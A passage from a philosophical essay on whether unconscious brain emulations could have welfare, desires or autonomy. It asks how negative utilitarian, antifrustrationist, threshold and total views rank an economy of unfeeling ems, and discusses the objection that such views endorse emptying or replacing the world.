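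Quinn explained the case differently, saying that the man doesn't think anything good will come of turning on radios. The spur has such a thought, or at least a state that works like one, since it can explain why its life is worth continuing. Smithies replies that a belief about value can't supply a reason of its own, because it only passes on whatever reasons support it. Andreas Mogensen (2025), in *Once More, Without Feeling*, is unconvinced. He argues that intuition or the testimony of others can justify people's beliefs about value, and he sees no argument that all such justification must come from feelings. I think Mogensen is more convincing here. If so, the radio man doesn't establish Smithies's second step, although the spur may still have reasons to act and no welfare.

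### Desires without experience

The philosopher Shelly Kagan goes further and holds that agency without any experience is enough for moral standing. His main example, which *Desire-Fulfilment and Consciousness* (Mogensen 2024) examines in detail, closely resembles the pleading spur. Robots on a distant planet make art, make friends and raise families, but according to our best science they aren't conscious. You capture a small one to cut it open, and its mother runs up and begs you to leave it alone. Kagan thinks it would obviously be wrong to carry on. He thinks this is because the robots have preferences about their own lives and act on them.

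In *Agential value*, Delon develops Kagan's idea into an account on which agency is an independent source of welfare. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) recommends that companies assess AI systems for robust agency as well as consciousness.

Mogensen shares Kagan's reaction to the robots but not his explanation. Corporations arguably have goals and act on them, yet nobody pities one when a court breaks it up. He thinks we respond to the robots because the mother seems to have emotions, such as desperation and anger, which corporations lack.

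He has a further reason to give emotion this role. If you leave the last slice of pizza because it would be rude to take it, you do what you most want in the sense that you chose it, but you also give something up. That makes sense if getting what you want benefits you only when you feel some enthusiasm for it, as you do for pizza but not for etiquette. Mogensen concludes that satisfying a desire can be good for someone only if the desire involves positive emotion or a disposition to it. Similarly, an outcome is bad for someone if it happens and they have a negative emotion towards it.

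This would establish premise (2) if every emotion were conscious. Mogensen thinks there is a reasonable case that some are not. A driver trying to control a skidding car may realise how frightened they were only afterwards, when they see the marks of their fingernails in the steering wheel. In experiments by Kent Berridge and Piotr Winkielman, participants saw happy, neutral or angry faces too briefly to be aware of them. The faces didn't change the mood participants reported, but did affect how much of a soft drink thirsty participants poured and drank.

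Critics reply that the participants may have had feelings too slight or brief to report. An emotion that a conscious person fails to notice is also very different from an emotion in something that is never conscious. No experiment has produced terror that the subject was unaware of, so Mogensen relies on the robots, though he warns against putting much weight on our reactions to them. He still thinks it reasonable to give at least modest credence to the view that a being with emotions but no consciousness could have welfare.

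Ems are unusually good candidates for having emotions they don't feel. Many theories tie emotion to the way a brain monitors its body, and Mogensen notes that this makes it harder to attribute emotions to language models, which have no bodies. An em would have a working model of the brain circuits that do the monitoring, and presumably a virtual body for them to monitor. If any state that functions as fear is fear, then the pleading spur is afraid even if it feels nothing.

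But the reasons for thinking that ems feel nothing may also be reasons for thinking that they have no desires. Defenders of IIT say that an emulated neuron has no causal power of its own, because all the causal power belongs to the processor. An emulated desire would then have none either, yet on the usual account a desire is a state that, together with beliefs, causes behaviour. If Pearce is right that a classical computer contains only separate bits, it contains no single subject that could have a desire. Some philosophers also hold that a mental state can be about something only if it has the right connection to consciousness, in which case an em that feels nothing has no desires.

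The view that unfeeling ems have real desires is therefore fairly specialised. It requires thinking that the right organisation is enough for desire and emotion but not for experience. People who think it is enough for all three believe that ems feel, and many who think it is enough for none will see the spur's begging as a simulation of wanting. The view is coherent, and Chalmers is willing to grant for the sake of argument that zombies have desires. But the view is hard to hold if IIT is one's reason for thinking that ems are unconscious.

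### Consent without welfare

Someone might wrong an em that feels nothing, even if nothing can harm it. In *Once More, Without Feeling*, Mogensen points out that some of our duties to each other don't rest on welfare. It is wrong to slip meat into a vegan housemate's stew, even if the protein would do them good. It is also wrong to kill someone painlessly against their will, even if the rest of their life contains nothing worth having. He thinks these duties rest on autonomy, the capacity to govern one's own life by rational reflection. If so, interfering with a being that has autonomy but no welfare could wrong it.

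Mogensen argues that duties to help people, unlike duties not to interfere with them, depend heavily on welfare. For example, someone who needs money for food has a claim on us, but someone who wants money to give to their church does not, even if they care about the church more. An autonomous em without welfare could therefore object to captivity, or to an employer copying it without permission, but could not demand a higher wage.

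Deleting a spur looks like interference if the spur owns its hardware. If the employer pays for the hardware and stops doing so, the spur's plea not to be deleted is closer to a request for money, even if only ten cents a year.

An employer's changes to an em's mind might matter too. Many philosophers think that a person is not autonomous if somebody else implanted their values. An em that still has its human original's values would therefore qualify as autonomous more easily than one whose employer has given it a passion for accounting. Unpleasantly, this implies that an employer could escape the duty to respect an em by altering its values thoroughly enough at the start.

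The argument is much stronger for Vulcans than for experienceless ems. Mogensen said in an interview published by Qureshi and Wiblin that he suspects autonomy requires consciousness after all. An autonomous agent needs justified beliefs about the world, and conscious experience may be what justifies them. People with blindsight can correctly guess whether an object is in a part of the visual field where they see nothing, but they don't seem justified in believing that it is there. An experienceless em would have something like blindsight for the whole world. One could reply that reliable perception is enough to justify a belief, but then it would probably justify beliefs in blindsight too.

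Someone who thinks unconscious ems are autonomous might instead hold that autonomy matters only in conscious beings. Mogensen worries that this resembles prejudice, since the same act would wrong a conscious agent but not an equally autonomous unconscious one. The charge seems too strong to me, because prejudice means ignoring someone's interests for an irrelevant reason, and the dispute is about whether consciousness is irrelevant.

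### Counting frustrated preferences

These disagreements matter most to people who give priority to preventing what is bad. If only felt suffering is bad, the ems in an unfeeling economy contribute nothing bad. According to negative preference utilitarianism, however, an outcome is better the fewer and weaker the frustrated preferences it contains. If unfelt preferences count, the unfeeling economy might be one of the worst outcomes anyone has described.

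Fehige (1998), in *A Pareto Principle for Possible People*, defends a closely related doctrine called antifrustrationism. Other things being equal, it is just as good for a preference not to exist as for it to exist and be satisfied. Since a frustrated preference is worse than a satisfied one, it must also be worse than no preference. If a satisfied preference scores zero and a frustrated one scores minus its strength, the score of a whole economy is

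V = −Σsᵢ

where sᵢ is the strength of each frustrated preference. V can never rise above zero. A trillion ems that get everything they want score the same as no ems, and a single disappointment among them makes the total negative.

Spurs could lower that total very quickly. At a thousand times human speed, a subjective hour takes 3.6 seconds, so a computer running hour-long spurs one after another would get through 24,000 a day, or nearly nine million a year. If only one in a hundred wanted to go on at the end of its hour, that computer would still frustrate about 88,000 such wishes a year. Roughly 60 million people die each year, and even if all of them want to live, about 700 of these computers would frustrate as many wishes. The spurs' wishes need not be weak, since each spur inherits its attachment to life from a human original.

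Whether deleting a spur frustrates its preferences depends on what it wants. Hanson expects spurs to see themselves as part of their originals. A spur that does so wants its original to carry on, and deleting the spur doesn't frustrate that. On a preference view, what matters is whom the spur wants to survive, not whether it is calm or frightened, as it was when the question was how much ems suffer. Deleting a spur that hopes for another day is therefore a loss even if the spur is calm.

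It also depends on what counts as frustration. In *Ill-Being for Desire Satisfactionists*, Heathwood (2022) asks what is bad for someone if satisfied desires are what is good. One possible answer is an unmet desire. If so, low wages are bad for billions of ems, because nearly every em would like to work less. Another answer, which Mogensen adopts, is getting something one has a negative emotion toward. On his view, a low wage isn't bad for an em that would like more pay but doesn't mind what it gets, but what happens to the pleading spur is still bad for it.

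None of this shows that the unfeeling economy is worse than the feeling one. The ems in both behave identically, so if unfelt desires are real desires, most of the same wishes go unmet in each. Someone who thinks that both frustration and suffering are bad can subtract the shared frustration and compare the economies on suffering and happiness, as before. The argument for relief therefore needs only a weaker premise than (2), namely that the unfeeling economy does no more unfelt harm to its ems than the feeling one does.

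A strict antifrustrationist counts only frustrated preferences and gives no extra weight to frustration that is felt. On this view, the conscious and unfeeling economies are nearly equal. They differ mainly in whether they satisfy preferences about experience, such as wanting to enjoy dinner or to avoid pain. In the unfeeling economy, every wish to avoid pain is satisfied, but no wish for enjoyment is, even though the ems say dinner was delicious. If ems can want real enjoyment without ever having had any, and if most of them would have lived fairly pleasant lives as conscious beings, a strict antifrustrationist may have to rank the unfeeling economy below the conscious one, even though only the conscious one contains suffering.

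## How suffering-focused views rank a world without experience

If only experience counts, an economy of unfeeling ems has a value of zero, however much its workers produce or complain. Views that count frustrated preferences can score it very differently, as antifrustrationism does. Leaving aside everyone outside the economy for now, premise (3) of the argument for relief holds if the feeling economy scores below zero. Suffering-focused views differ on whether it does. A mild one can give nearly the same verdict as the total view, while a strict one ranks the unfeeling economy higher even if only one feeling em in a trillion would ever feel a minor pain.

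### The main views

The usual classification comes from the philosopher Toby Ord, who set it out in a 2013 essay in order to reject everything in it. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Ord's "Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian"* quotes his four definitions:

- Absolute negative utilitarianism: only suffering counts.
- Lexical negative utilitarianism: happiness counts too, but no amount of it can outweigh any suffering, however slight. Happiness therefore matters only between outcomes that contain equal suffering.
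- The lexical threshold view: some suffering is so bad that no amount of happiness can outweigh it, though happiness can outweigh milder suffering.
- The weighted view, which Ord calls "weak": a unit of suffering counts as much as k units of happiness, where k is more than 1. (This is the weight written w in the argument for relief.)

Ord wrote that no mainstream philosopher had ever supported negative utilitarianism. The Center replies by listing philosophers who have defended each of these views or something close to it, including Schopenhauer for the absolute view and Jamie Mayerfeld for the weighted one. Clark Wolf's theory is an example of the lexical view because, in Simon Knutsson's description, it ranks outcomes first by how much misery they contain. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, adds that negative utilitarianism can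 be a theory of which outcomes are better or of which acts are right. Only the first kind of theory matters for ranking em economies.

Ajantaival (2021), in *Minimalist axiologies and positive lives*, describes a wider family of "minimalist" views. Each holds that the less there is of some bad thing, such as pain, craving or unmet needs, the better. Nothing is good except by reducing the bad thing, so the best possible state is one without any of it. Absolute negative utilitarianism is the minimalist view on which the bad thing is suffering. An unfeeling economy scores zero on both this view and the total view, but zero is the best possible score only on absolute negative utilitarianism, since scores on the total view can be positive or negative.

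### A worked example

In an invented example, 99 per cent of lives in an em economy are worth +10, all of it happiness, and 1 per cent are worth −100, all of it suffering. The average life then contributes 9.9 units of happiness and 1 unit of suffering. If instead 10 per cent of the lives are worth −100 and the rest +10, the averages are 9 units of happiness and 10 of suffering. The same economy without consciousness scores zero in both cases.

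| View | 1% of lives at −100 | 10% of lives at −100 | When is the unfeeling version better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | +8.9 | −1 | Only at 10% |
| Weighted, k = 2 | +7.9 | −11 | Only at 10% |
| Weighted, k = 20 | −10.1 | −191 | In both cases |
| Absolute, or minimalist about suffering | −1 | −10 | In both cases |
| Lexical | Some suffering, so worse than none | Some suffering, so worse than none | In both cases |
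| Threshold, if −100 is beyond it | No happiness can make up for it | No happiness can make up for it | In both cases |
| Threshold, if −100 is not beyond it | +8.9, if milder suffering trades one for one | −1, on the same rule | Only at 10% |

With 1 per cent of lives at −100, a view that gives suffering weight k scores the feeling economy at 9.9 − k, so it ranks the unfeeling version higher only if k exceeds 9.9. Someone who gives suffering double weight is suffering-focused by Ord's definition, but should still see the unfeeling version as a serious loss. Premise (3) therefore doesn't follow from giving suffering some priority. In this example, it requires a weight above 9.9 or a refusal to trade suffering against happiness at all.

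The total view changes sides when one life in eleven is worth −100, and beyond that point a classical utilitarian would be relieved too.

Averages are misleading for the threshold view. If a life at −100 is beyond the threshold, one such life in a trillion is enough to rank the economy below a world without experience, just as ten billion would be. A larger economy is more likely to contain at least one such life.

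The total view also has trouble with economies like Hanson's. Compare a billion people whose lives are worth +100 each with an em economy of two billion lives at −100 and a trillion at +1. The people's lives add up to 100 billion and the ems' to 800 billion, so the total view prefers the em economy. Philosophers call this the Very Repugnant Conclusion. All minimalist views avoid it, which Ajantaival counts in their favour. But much of the discomfort may come from how little the trillion lives are worth, rather than from the suffering. If those lives were also worth +100, many people would accept the trade, while a minimalist view would refuse it at any ratio of good lives to bad.

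### Suffering within a life and across lives

Good lives contain some suffering too. Suppose that each life worth +10 consists of 15 units of happiness and 5 of suffering, so no life is worse than before. The total view still gives +8.9, but the average life now contains 14.85 units of happiness and 5.95 of suffering, so a weighted view prefers the unfeeling version once the weight k exceeds about 2.5. Many people might accept a weight that high.

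Ord objects to applying the weight in this way. A hungry person at the cinema may decide that the end of the film is worth the hunger. If their hunger counts several times over, a weighted view can imply that staying is wrong, even though staying affects nobody else and is better for them in their own judgment. Contestabile (2016), in *Why I'm (Not) a Negative Utilitarian*, accepts the objection and proposes applying extra weight only across lives. Happiness and suffering within a life can then offset each other as the person judges, and the weight applies only to lives that are negative overall. This version raises the threshold for k back to 9.9.

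Contestabile also discusses Johan Gustafsson's counterexample to the absolute view. In one outcome, everyone has a century of pure bliss and then a pinprick. In the other, one person is tortured for a century and everyone else feels nothing for that time. With enough people, the pinpricks add up to more suffering than the torture, so the absolute view prefers the second outcome. The em version would compare a huge population of blissful ems who each prick a finger with an equally large population of unfeeling ems and one tortured human. Weighting across lives avoids the problem because every life in the first outcome is extremely good.

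But giving extra weight to lives that are bad overall also requires a way to count lives, which is hard in an economy full of spurs. Suppose an em's own life is worth +10 and its thousand spurs each have a slightly unpleasant hour worth −0.005. If the spurs are parts of the em's life, as Hanson expects ems to think, that life is worth +5 and no extra weight applies. If each spur has a life of its own, and bad lives are weighted by a factor of k, the total is 10 − 5k, which is negative for any k above 2. The hours feel the same either way, so it is odd for their moral weight to depend on how we count lives.

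### Mogensen's argument for a threshold

In *The weight of suffering*, Mogensen (2022) derives the threshold view from five assumptions that look much more modest than the view itself. The view seems hard to defend, because it lets one terrible life outweigh any number of wonderful ones. Mogensen doesn't claim that it is true, and is at least as interested in what we would have to give up to avoid it.

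Call a life "lousy" if it is almost but not quite worth living, and "tortured" if it is one of long, extreme agony. The assumptions are:

- Completeness: of any two populations, one is at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Separability: adding the same unaffected people to both sides of a comparison doesn't change the result.
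- The torture premise: some number of tortured lives is worse than any number of lousy lives.
- The outweighing premise: whatever good lives we add to a world, adding enough bad lives along with them makes the world worse, even if the bad lives are only lousy.

The first half of the proof shows that a single tortured life is worse than any number of lousy ones. Suppose instead that one tortured life were at least as good as a million lousy lives. By separability, two tortured lives would be at least as good as one tortured life plus a million lousy ones, which would be at least as good as two million lousy lives. Repeating the step shows that ten billion tortured lives would be at least as good as ten billion times a million lousy ones. If ten billion is the number in the torture premise, this contradicts the premise, and the same reasoning works for any other number.

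For the second half, let X be everyone who will exist anyway, Y any number of happy ems, L a lousy life and T a tortured one, and read ">" as "is better than". For some number n:

X > X + Y + nL (the outweighing premise)

nL > T (the first half of the proof)

X + Y + nL > X + Y + T (separability)

X > X + Y + T (transitivity)

So it is better to add nobody than to add the happy ems and one tortured em. If unfeeling ems count for nothing, a world with an unfeeling economy also has value X. Premise (3) is then true of any feeling economy that contains even one such life.

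### Ways out of the argument

Mogensen finds it plausible to give up completeness, since two populations may not be equally good even though neither is better than the other. Even without completeness, the rest of the proof shows that no amount of happiness can make up for some fixed number of tortured lives. If that number is ten billion, a population of a trillion ems reaches it when 1 per cent of them have tortured lives.

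He cannot take rejecting transitivity seriously. Rejecting separability would mean that whether we should create new ems could depend on the lives of people they will never affect, such as the ancient Egyptians. That leaves the two premises about value.

The most natural way to reject the torture premise is to accept that enough lousy lives would be worse than ten billion lives of unbroken agony. Philosophers call this the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion. The total view implies it, and some philosophers say they can't see what is repugnant about it. One could instead say that neither population is worse than the other. But with the remaining premises, this still implies that a feeling economy with enough tortured ems would not be at least as good as an unfeeling one. Someone who takes this view can't call the unfeeling economy a loss, though they may not find it a relief.

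Rejecting the outweighing premise means accepting that some lives are so good that no number of lousy lives could cancel them out. Mogensen describes a theory with this result, lexical total utilitarianism, which gives each life two scores, a and b. Score a measures how well the life goes in deep and important respects, such as autonomy or meaning, and b covers lesser pleasures and pains. In the simplest version, the theory adds up each score across the population and ranks populations by total a, using total b only to break ties. A lousy life has a = 0 and b below zero, so a single life with a above zero outweighs any number of lousy lives.

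This ranks the feeling economy above an unfeeling one only if its ems have deep goods in their lives. If the all-work ems that Bostrom feared are mildly content, each might score (0, 1), while a tortured em scores (−1, −50). A trillion mildly content ems and one tortured em add up to (−1, 999,999,999,950), which is worse than the (0, 0) of an unfeeling economy because the first score is lower. Someone who avoids Mogensen's conclusion in this way would still have to accept premise (3) for an economy of contented ems with no deep goods and one torture victim.

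Mogensen points out that most animals live so briefly that even their bad lives may be only barely not worth living, and a spur that has a dull or anxious hour is in a similar position. Enough of those hours could outweigh the best lives in the economy if the outweighing premise is true, but they might never do so if it is false.

### Is any suffering beyond compensation?

Some people find the threshold view compelling without a proof. In Ursula Le Guin's story about the city of Omelas, everyone else is happy on condition that one child lives in misery in a cellar, and some citizens walk away. Mogensen suspects that readers sympathise with them because the city uses the child, which is wrong however much happiness results. When he imagines instead that the child lives in a distant country and that rescuing her would destroy the city's happiness, he no longer feels that her misery must end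 whatever the consequences.

In *Comments on Mogensen's "The weight of suffering"*, an essay for the Center for Reducing Suffering, Vinding replies that the child's life, though horrific, is nowhere near the worst possible, so the threshold could lie beyond it. Vinding also thinks that imagining the destruction of a happy city brings in other wrongs and a bias towards the status quo. A fairer test would be whether to create the city and the child in the first place. This reply is strong for ems not yet built, because choosing unfeeling hardware for them takes happiness from no one, but it is weaker for conscious ems that already exist, because moving them to such hardware would end their experience.

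*Pessimism about the Future*, by the philosopher Roger Crisp, puts the threshold much lower than a lifetime of agony. Crisp argues that it is as reasonable to think no amount of good could counterbalance an hour of severe torture by electric shock, with its terror and humiliation, as to think some amount could. He claims only that the view is reasonable, partly because hardly anyone who judges the matter has been through such an hour. Even those who have may be unable to recall how it felt. The writer Harriet Martineau, who had a painful tumour, reported that she could remember the fact of her pain but not the sensation. A tortured spur could reach Crisp's threshold within its short life, though that life might not count as one of Mogensen's tortured lives.

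Ord's main objection is about where such a threshold could lie. He considers a series of pains from agony down to a pinprick, each barely milder than the one before. If every step makes only a finite difference, agony is only finitely worse than a pinprick, and enough happiness should be able to outweigh it. Otherwise, some barely noticeable step must make an infinite difference. Knutsson replies that one can hold that agony is worse than any number of pinpricks without calling it infinitely worse. The Center adds that Ord assumes value adds up like ordinary numbers, which a threshold view denies.

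Crisp answers that we know a smooth head is bald and a shaggy one isn't, even if no single hair marks the boundary. In the same way, we may know that torture is agony and that a sore hangnail isn't. The comparison shows that a vague boundary can separate clear cases. But very little depends on whether someone is bald, so it does less to explain why so much should depend on whether a pain counts as agony.

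*Against negative utilitarianism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports another reply by Knutsson, that extra happiness adds less and less value as the total grows. If all the happiness in the world could never be worth more than 50, it could not make up for a life at −100, and no pain on Ord's list would need to be special. But then whether another happy em adds anything would depend on how many happy beings already exist. That violates separability, so someone who gives this reply can't also rely on Mogensen's proof.

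Crisp considers a further objection. It seems reasonable to prefer a painless death to an hour of torture followed by as long a happy life as one likes, but it would seem absurd to prefer death if that hour were split into 3,600 single seconds scattered over many happy years. He answers that people may underestimate what the seconds add up to, and that much of the horror of torture is dread of what comes next. The case is less far-fetched for ems, since a torturer could run 3,600 copies for a second each. Those copies might stay below the threshold if dread is what takes an hour of torture over it, but not if the threshold depends on the total pain.

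### A weaker asymmetry

Many people who reject all of these views still think that creating a miserable person makes the world worse, while creating a happy one makes it neither better nor worse. Philosophers call this the procreation asymmetry. It seems to favour the unfeeling economy, because miserable ems count against the feeling economy and happy ems don't count in its favour.

Mogensen argues that this doesn't follow. In an example adapted from his, there is at first one human, whose life is worth 5. Adding two ems whose lives are worth 1 each is neutral, so the world without ems isn't better than the world with them. Changing the ems' lives to −1 and 5 is plausibly an improvement, because one em gains more than the other loses. If the world without ems were better than this improved world, it would also be better than the original world with ems, which it isn't. So adding a bad life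 and a good one together need not make things worse.

Under the procreation asymmetry, adding a happy life is neutral in a "greedy" way, meaning that it can absorb the badness of adding a miserable one. Someone who holds only this view can therefore deny that the unconscious economy is a loss, but has no general reason to call it an improvement.

### Better, good and best

A score of zero beats −1, but that doesn't make it a good score, or the best one available.

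On the total and weighted views, a world at zero is neither good nor bad. On minimalist views it is perfect, but contains nothing of positive value. Ajantaival imagines creating a sealed box that has no effect on anything outside it, and says that on a minimalist view nothing inside could make the box positively good. An economy of unconscious ems could still be valuable for what it did for others, for example by curing a painful disease.

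In *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics*, Vinding says that he found a world without experience tragic when he was a classical utilitarian. He reasoned that death is bad because it leaves less conscious life, so failing to create a happy life must be bad for the same reason. He now thinks that death is bad because of the suffering and frustrated wishes it involves, and someone who never exists has neither. On this view, killing people to make room for unfeeling ems could be terrible, but it would be no tragedy if the ems' world had been without experience from the start.

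Em suffering is zero if ems feel nothing, and also if nobody ever builds them. Apart from any effects on others, anyone who is relieved that ems feel nothing should therefore be just as relieved if there are no ems. The absence of feeling is a reason to prefer unfeeling ems to feeling ones, but not a reason to build any.

To judge whether the unfeeling economy is the best outcome, it is better to compare it with a future of secure happiness, in which every life is worth +10 and nobody suffers or is at risk of suffering. The total view, the weighted view and Ord's version of the threshold view all rank the happy future higher. The lexical view does too, because neither future contains suffering and happiness breaks the tie. The absolute view ranks the two equally, as does any minimalist view if the happy future is also free of whatever that view counts as bad.

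Ord thinks this tie refutes the absolute view. He imagines a joyful utopia that is about to lose almost all of its happiness, leaving its people with muzak and potatoes, and says you would have to be crazy not to mind. The Center answers that nobody in the resulting world is at all troubled, and that the choice looks different if we imagine creating one of the two worlds from nothing. Then nobody seems to be losing anything. But on the absolute view, a designer who could make a future happy without any sacrifice would still have no reason to do so, which is hard to believe. Using happiness as a tie-breaker avoids this result and keeps the full priority for suffering.

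The tie-breaker matters only if the happy future contains no suffering. If one person in it pricks a thumb on a rose, both the absolute and the lexical views prefer the unfeeling economy. The Center defends this by saying that the pain has a victim, while the missing happiness has none. Most people will think the pleasure of smelling the rose makes up for the prick. The threshold view allows any number of pricked thumbs as long as nobody's suffering crosses the threshold. A weighted view with k = 20 prefers the happy future as long as the average life in it contains less than half a unit of suffering for its ten units of happiness.

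## Does calling it a relief commit anyone to wanting an empty world?

Anyone who ranks a world without feeling above one with suffering seems to have a reason to create the world without feeling. Philosophers have raised this objection to negative utilitarianism since the 1950s. The best-known version is in R. N. Smart's *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958), a two-page reply to Karl Popper's proposal that ethics should demand the least avoidable suffering for all.

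Smart imagines a ruler whose weapon can destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. Everyone alive will suffer at least a little before dying naturally, so using the weapon would reduce suffering, and negative utilitarianism implies that the ruler has a duty to use it. Smart assumes we would all call this wicked. Ord adds that a thoroughgoing negative utilitarian would support destruction "even by violent means", because the violence would cause little suffering compared with everyday life.

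In the em version of Smart's thought experiment, the ruler has a machine that painlessly scans everyone overnight, destroys their brains and starts an unfeeling emulation of each person in an artificial body. By morning, human experience has ended, just as it would have after Smart's explosion. Anyone who calls an unfeeling em economy a relief has to explain why the ruler shouldn't use the machine.

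This is harder to answer than the original in one respect. Smart admitted that even painless murder causes grief and may leave a family without a breadwinner, and he imagined a state licensing system to limit the damage. With the machine, the breadwinner still goes to work the day after being replaced. Even if the ruler replaces only one member of a family, the others can't tell that there is anyone to mourn.

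### Who has to answer it

Many people can be relieved that ems feel nothing without wanting an empty world. The argument for relief compares an economy of unfeeling ems with one of feeling ems, and it doesn't depend on any claim about human lives. Suppose feeling ems would have had 10 units of suffering for every 9 of happiness, while people have 2 units of suffering for every 9 of happiness. Someone who counts suffering double would prefer unfeeling ems to feeling ones, because the ems' weighted suffering (20) exceeds their happiness (9). The same person would oppose replacing people with unfeeling ems, because people's weighted suffering (4) is less than their happiness (9). A classical utilitarian who expects feeling ems to be miserable can also hold both views.

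The stricter views can't avoid the conclusion this way. On the absolute and lexical views, any suffering in human lives makes the replacement an improvement. On the threshold view, one person whose suffering passes the threshold is enough, and unless the threshold is extraordinarily high, someone alive today has presumably passed it.

### Uploading by mistake

Voluntary uploading is a better test of what people think about outcomes than a mass killing, because the killing itself is so repellent. Suppose a retired teacher goes to a clinic that replaces ageing bodies with emulations. She expects to wake up in the machine and go on feeling much as she does now. The scan destroys her brain while she is under anaesthetic. The em wakes, says it feels wonderful and rings her daughter. Suppose also that IIT is true and the clinic uses ordinary computers, so the em feels nothing. Her friends hear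 that the procedure went well and book their own appointments, and within a century every remaining human has chosen to upload.

Nobody suffered and nobody used force, yet most people will think something went badly wrong. One explanation is that the teacher lost years of happiness. Supporters of the total, weighted and threshold views can all give this explanation, but supporters of the absolute view can't.

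Another explanation is that she wanted to go on feeling and didn't get to. The wish belonged to a conscious woman, so this explanation doesn't rely on the disputed idea that unfeeling ems have desires. It only requires that something can be bad for her without her noticing. Knutsson and Vinding (2024), in *Introduction to suffering-focused ethics*, point out that suffering-focused views can include this idea. On such a view, death can be bad for a person who prefers to live, even if nothing is ever positively good for anyone.

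However, a view that adds up frustrated wishes may favour the upload. If her wish to go on feeling has a strength of 100, and her remaining years would have brought smaller disappointments adding up to 150, the upload reduces the total from 150 to 100, not counting anything the em wants.

Her consent is also defective. She agreed to move into a machine, and the clinic killed her, much as if she had asked for a sleeping pill and been given poison. *Exit Duty Generator* (Häyry 2023) offers a negative utilitarianism that can object to this, because it recognises two basic needs, to avoid suffering and to run one's own life. Häyry thinks it would be rational for humanity to choose extinction unanimously, though nobody would have a duty to do so, and he rules out imposing it on people who want to survive.

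The teacher falls between these cases because she chose the operation but not the end of her experience. Häyry recommends assuming, where evidence is lacking, that people have not accepted the frustration of a basic need. By that rule, we should assume she hasn't accepted it. If she can't protect herself, others have at least a provisional duty to help her, most obviously by telling her that the operation would end her experience.

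Someone who holds that only felt suffering counts can't use any of these explanations. Suppose the clinic's receptionist holds that view and knows that IIT is true. The teacher asks whether she will still be able to feel things. If only the suffering the teacher would otherwise feel matters, the receptionist should lie and say yes. This problem is more serious than Smart's ruler because it requires only a lie, which the em's behaviour will never expose.

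### Killing people to make room for happy ems

Knutsson (*The world destruction argument*, 2019) replies that philosophers who use Smart's objection often favour traditional utilitarianism, which has the same problem. In a case he calls Suboptimal Earth, someone can kill everybody and replace us with new beings, such as sentient machines, whose total well-being is slightly greater than ours would have been. If the right act is whatever has the best outcome on the total view, killing and replacing us would be right.

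Feeling ems fit this role very well. A trillion ems at the speed Hanson expects would have 125,000 years of experience for every year of human experience, assuming eight billion humans. Even if a year of em life were worth only a thousandth of a human year, the ems would contribute 125 times as much value as humanity does. Humans could live alongside the ems, but the land and electricity humans use could run more ems. On the total view, killing the humans would be right if the extra ems were worth more than the humans, unless the killing had bad enough side effects.

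Some philosophers welcome the replacement of humanity. Shiller argues in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* that we should engineer our own extinction so that the planet's resources can go to artificial creatures with better lives. Knutsson quotes the utilitarian Torbjörn Tännsjö looking forward to a sky full of "blissful robots", but notes that Tännsjö may have a peaceful, gradual replacement in mind.

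The total and absolute views differ on which ems should replace us. If 1 per cent of feeling ems had terrible lives and the rest had good ones, the total view could still justify killing people to make room for them. On the absolute view, this would be wrong if the ems suffered more in total than the people would have. But unfeeling ems would also be better than people on the total view if humanity's future held more suffering than happiness.

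Knutsson thinks the total view has worse implications, because killing to prevent something bad, as when a police officer shoots an attacker or a vet puts down an injured animal, seems less objectionable to him than killing to create extra happiness. These examples do little to justify the ruler's killings, though, because most of the people the ruler would kill want to live and are neither dangerous like the attacker nor in agony like the animal.

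Ajantaival (2022), in *Peacefulness, nonviolence, and experientialist minimalism*, describes a related problem for every consequentialist who thinks that only experience counts. Suppose a world is full of knowledge, achievement and relationships, but nobody in it feels pleasure or pain. These consequentialists' views all imply that ending that world painlessly would be better than adding the slightest pain to it. An unfeeling em economy is such a world, so a classical utilitarian should be willing to switch it all off to spare one person a pinprick, if nothing else depended on the economy.

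These comparisons work against a total utilitarian who cites Smart as a reason to prefer the total view, but not against someone who thinks both killings are wrong and rejects both theories. Knutsson claims only that the objection is no reason to choose traditional utilitarianism over negative utilitarianism, so his reply weakens the objection without refuting it.

### Ranking an outcome and bringing it about

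When someone dies after a long and painful illness, the family may feel relieved, but hardly any of them think this would have entitled them to smother the patient. Judging one outcome better than another is different from being allowed to cause it, so *Varieties of minimalist moral views* (Ajantaival, 2023) separates minimalist views about value from minimalist views about what to do.

This distinction defeats the objection for anyone who thinks right action involves more than producing the best outcome. It doesn't help act-utilitarians, who think the right act is the available one with the best outcome.

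Consequentialist minimalists instead distinguish thought experiments from practice. Ajantaival accepts that, if nothing else were affected, it would be better to end a near-perfect paradise than to let one small problem arise in it. Like Vinding on Omelas, he attributes resistance to this conclusion to status quo bias, and suggests asking whether we would create that world from nothing. Vinding (2020), in *Suffering-Focused Ethics*, accepts that it could in theory be right to end all sentient life painlessly if the alternative was continued extreme suffering. He adds that it could be better still to remove the extreme suffering and let life go on.

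But the teacher already exists and has asked the receptionist a question. Vinding also says in a footnote that he is not claiming that ending a world is morally equivalent to not creating it.

Both writers firmly oppose trying to empty the world in practice. They expect any attempt to backfire by making the future less cooperative and less concerned about suffering. Even a small increase in the chance of a terrible future could outweigh the suffering prevented. If, to use invented numbers, a decent future contains 1 unit of suffering and a terrible one 1,000, an attempt with a 10 per cent chance of ending everything would prevent 0.1 units on average if the future would otherwise be decent. If the attempt also made the terrible future more likely by one chance in 5,000, it would add about 0.2 units, twice what it prevented.

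They also point out that nobody knows whether an Earth without people would mean less suffering overall, since wild animals would remain and other civilisations might do worse than ours. An empty world may look more attractive than it should because it reduces suffering to exactly zero. Ajantaival cites a study in which people preferred helping 225 people out of 300 to helping 230 out of 920, although most agreed on reflection that it is better to help the larger number.

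These are strong reasons not to use Smart's weapon, but they are weaker against the em version. Unfeeling ems that behave as we do could still help others elsewhere, which dead people can't. If people are already queueing at the clinic, a negative utilitarian who lets them in is not obviously refusing to cooperate. The main practical reasons left are the value of honesty and the chance that the ems do feel, in which case the receptionist's lie has helped to fill an economy with feeling ems.

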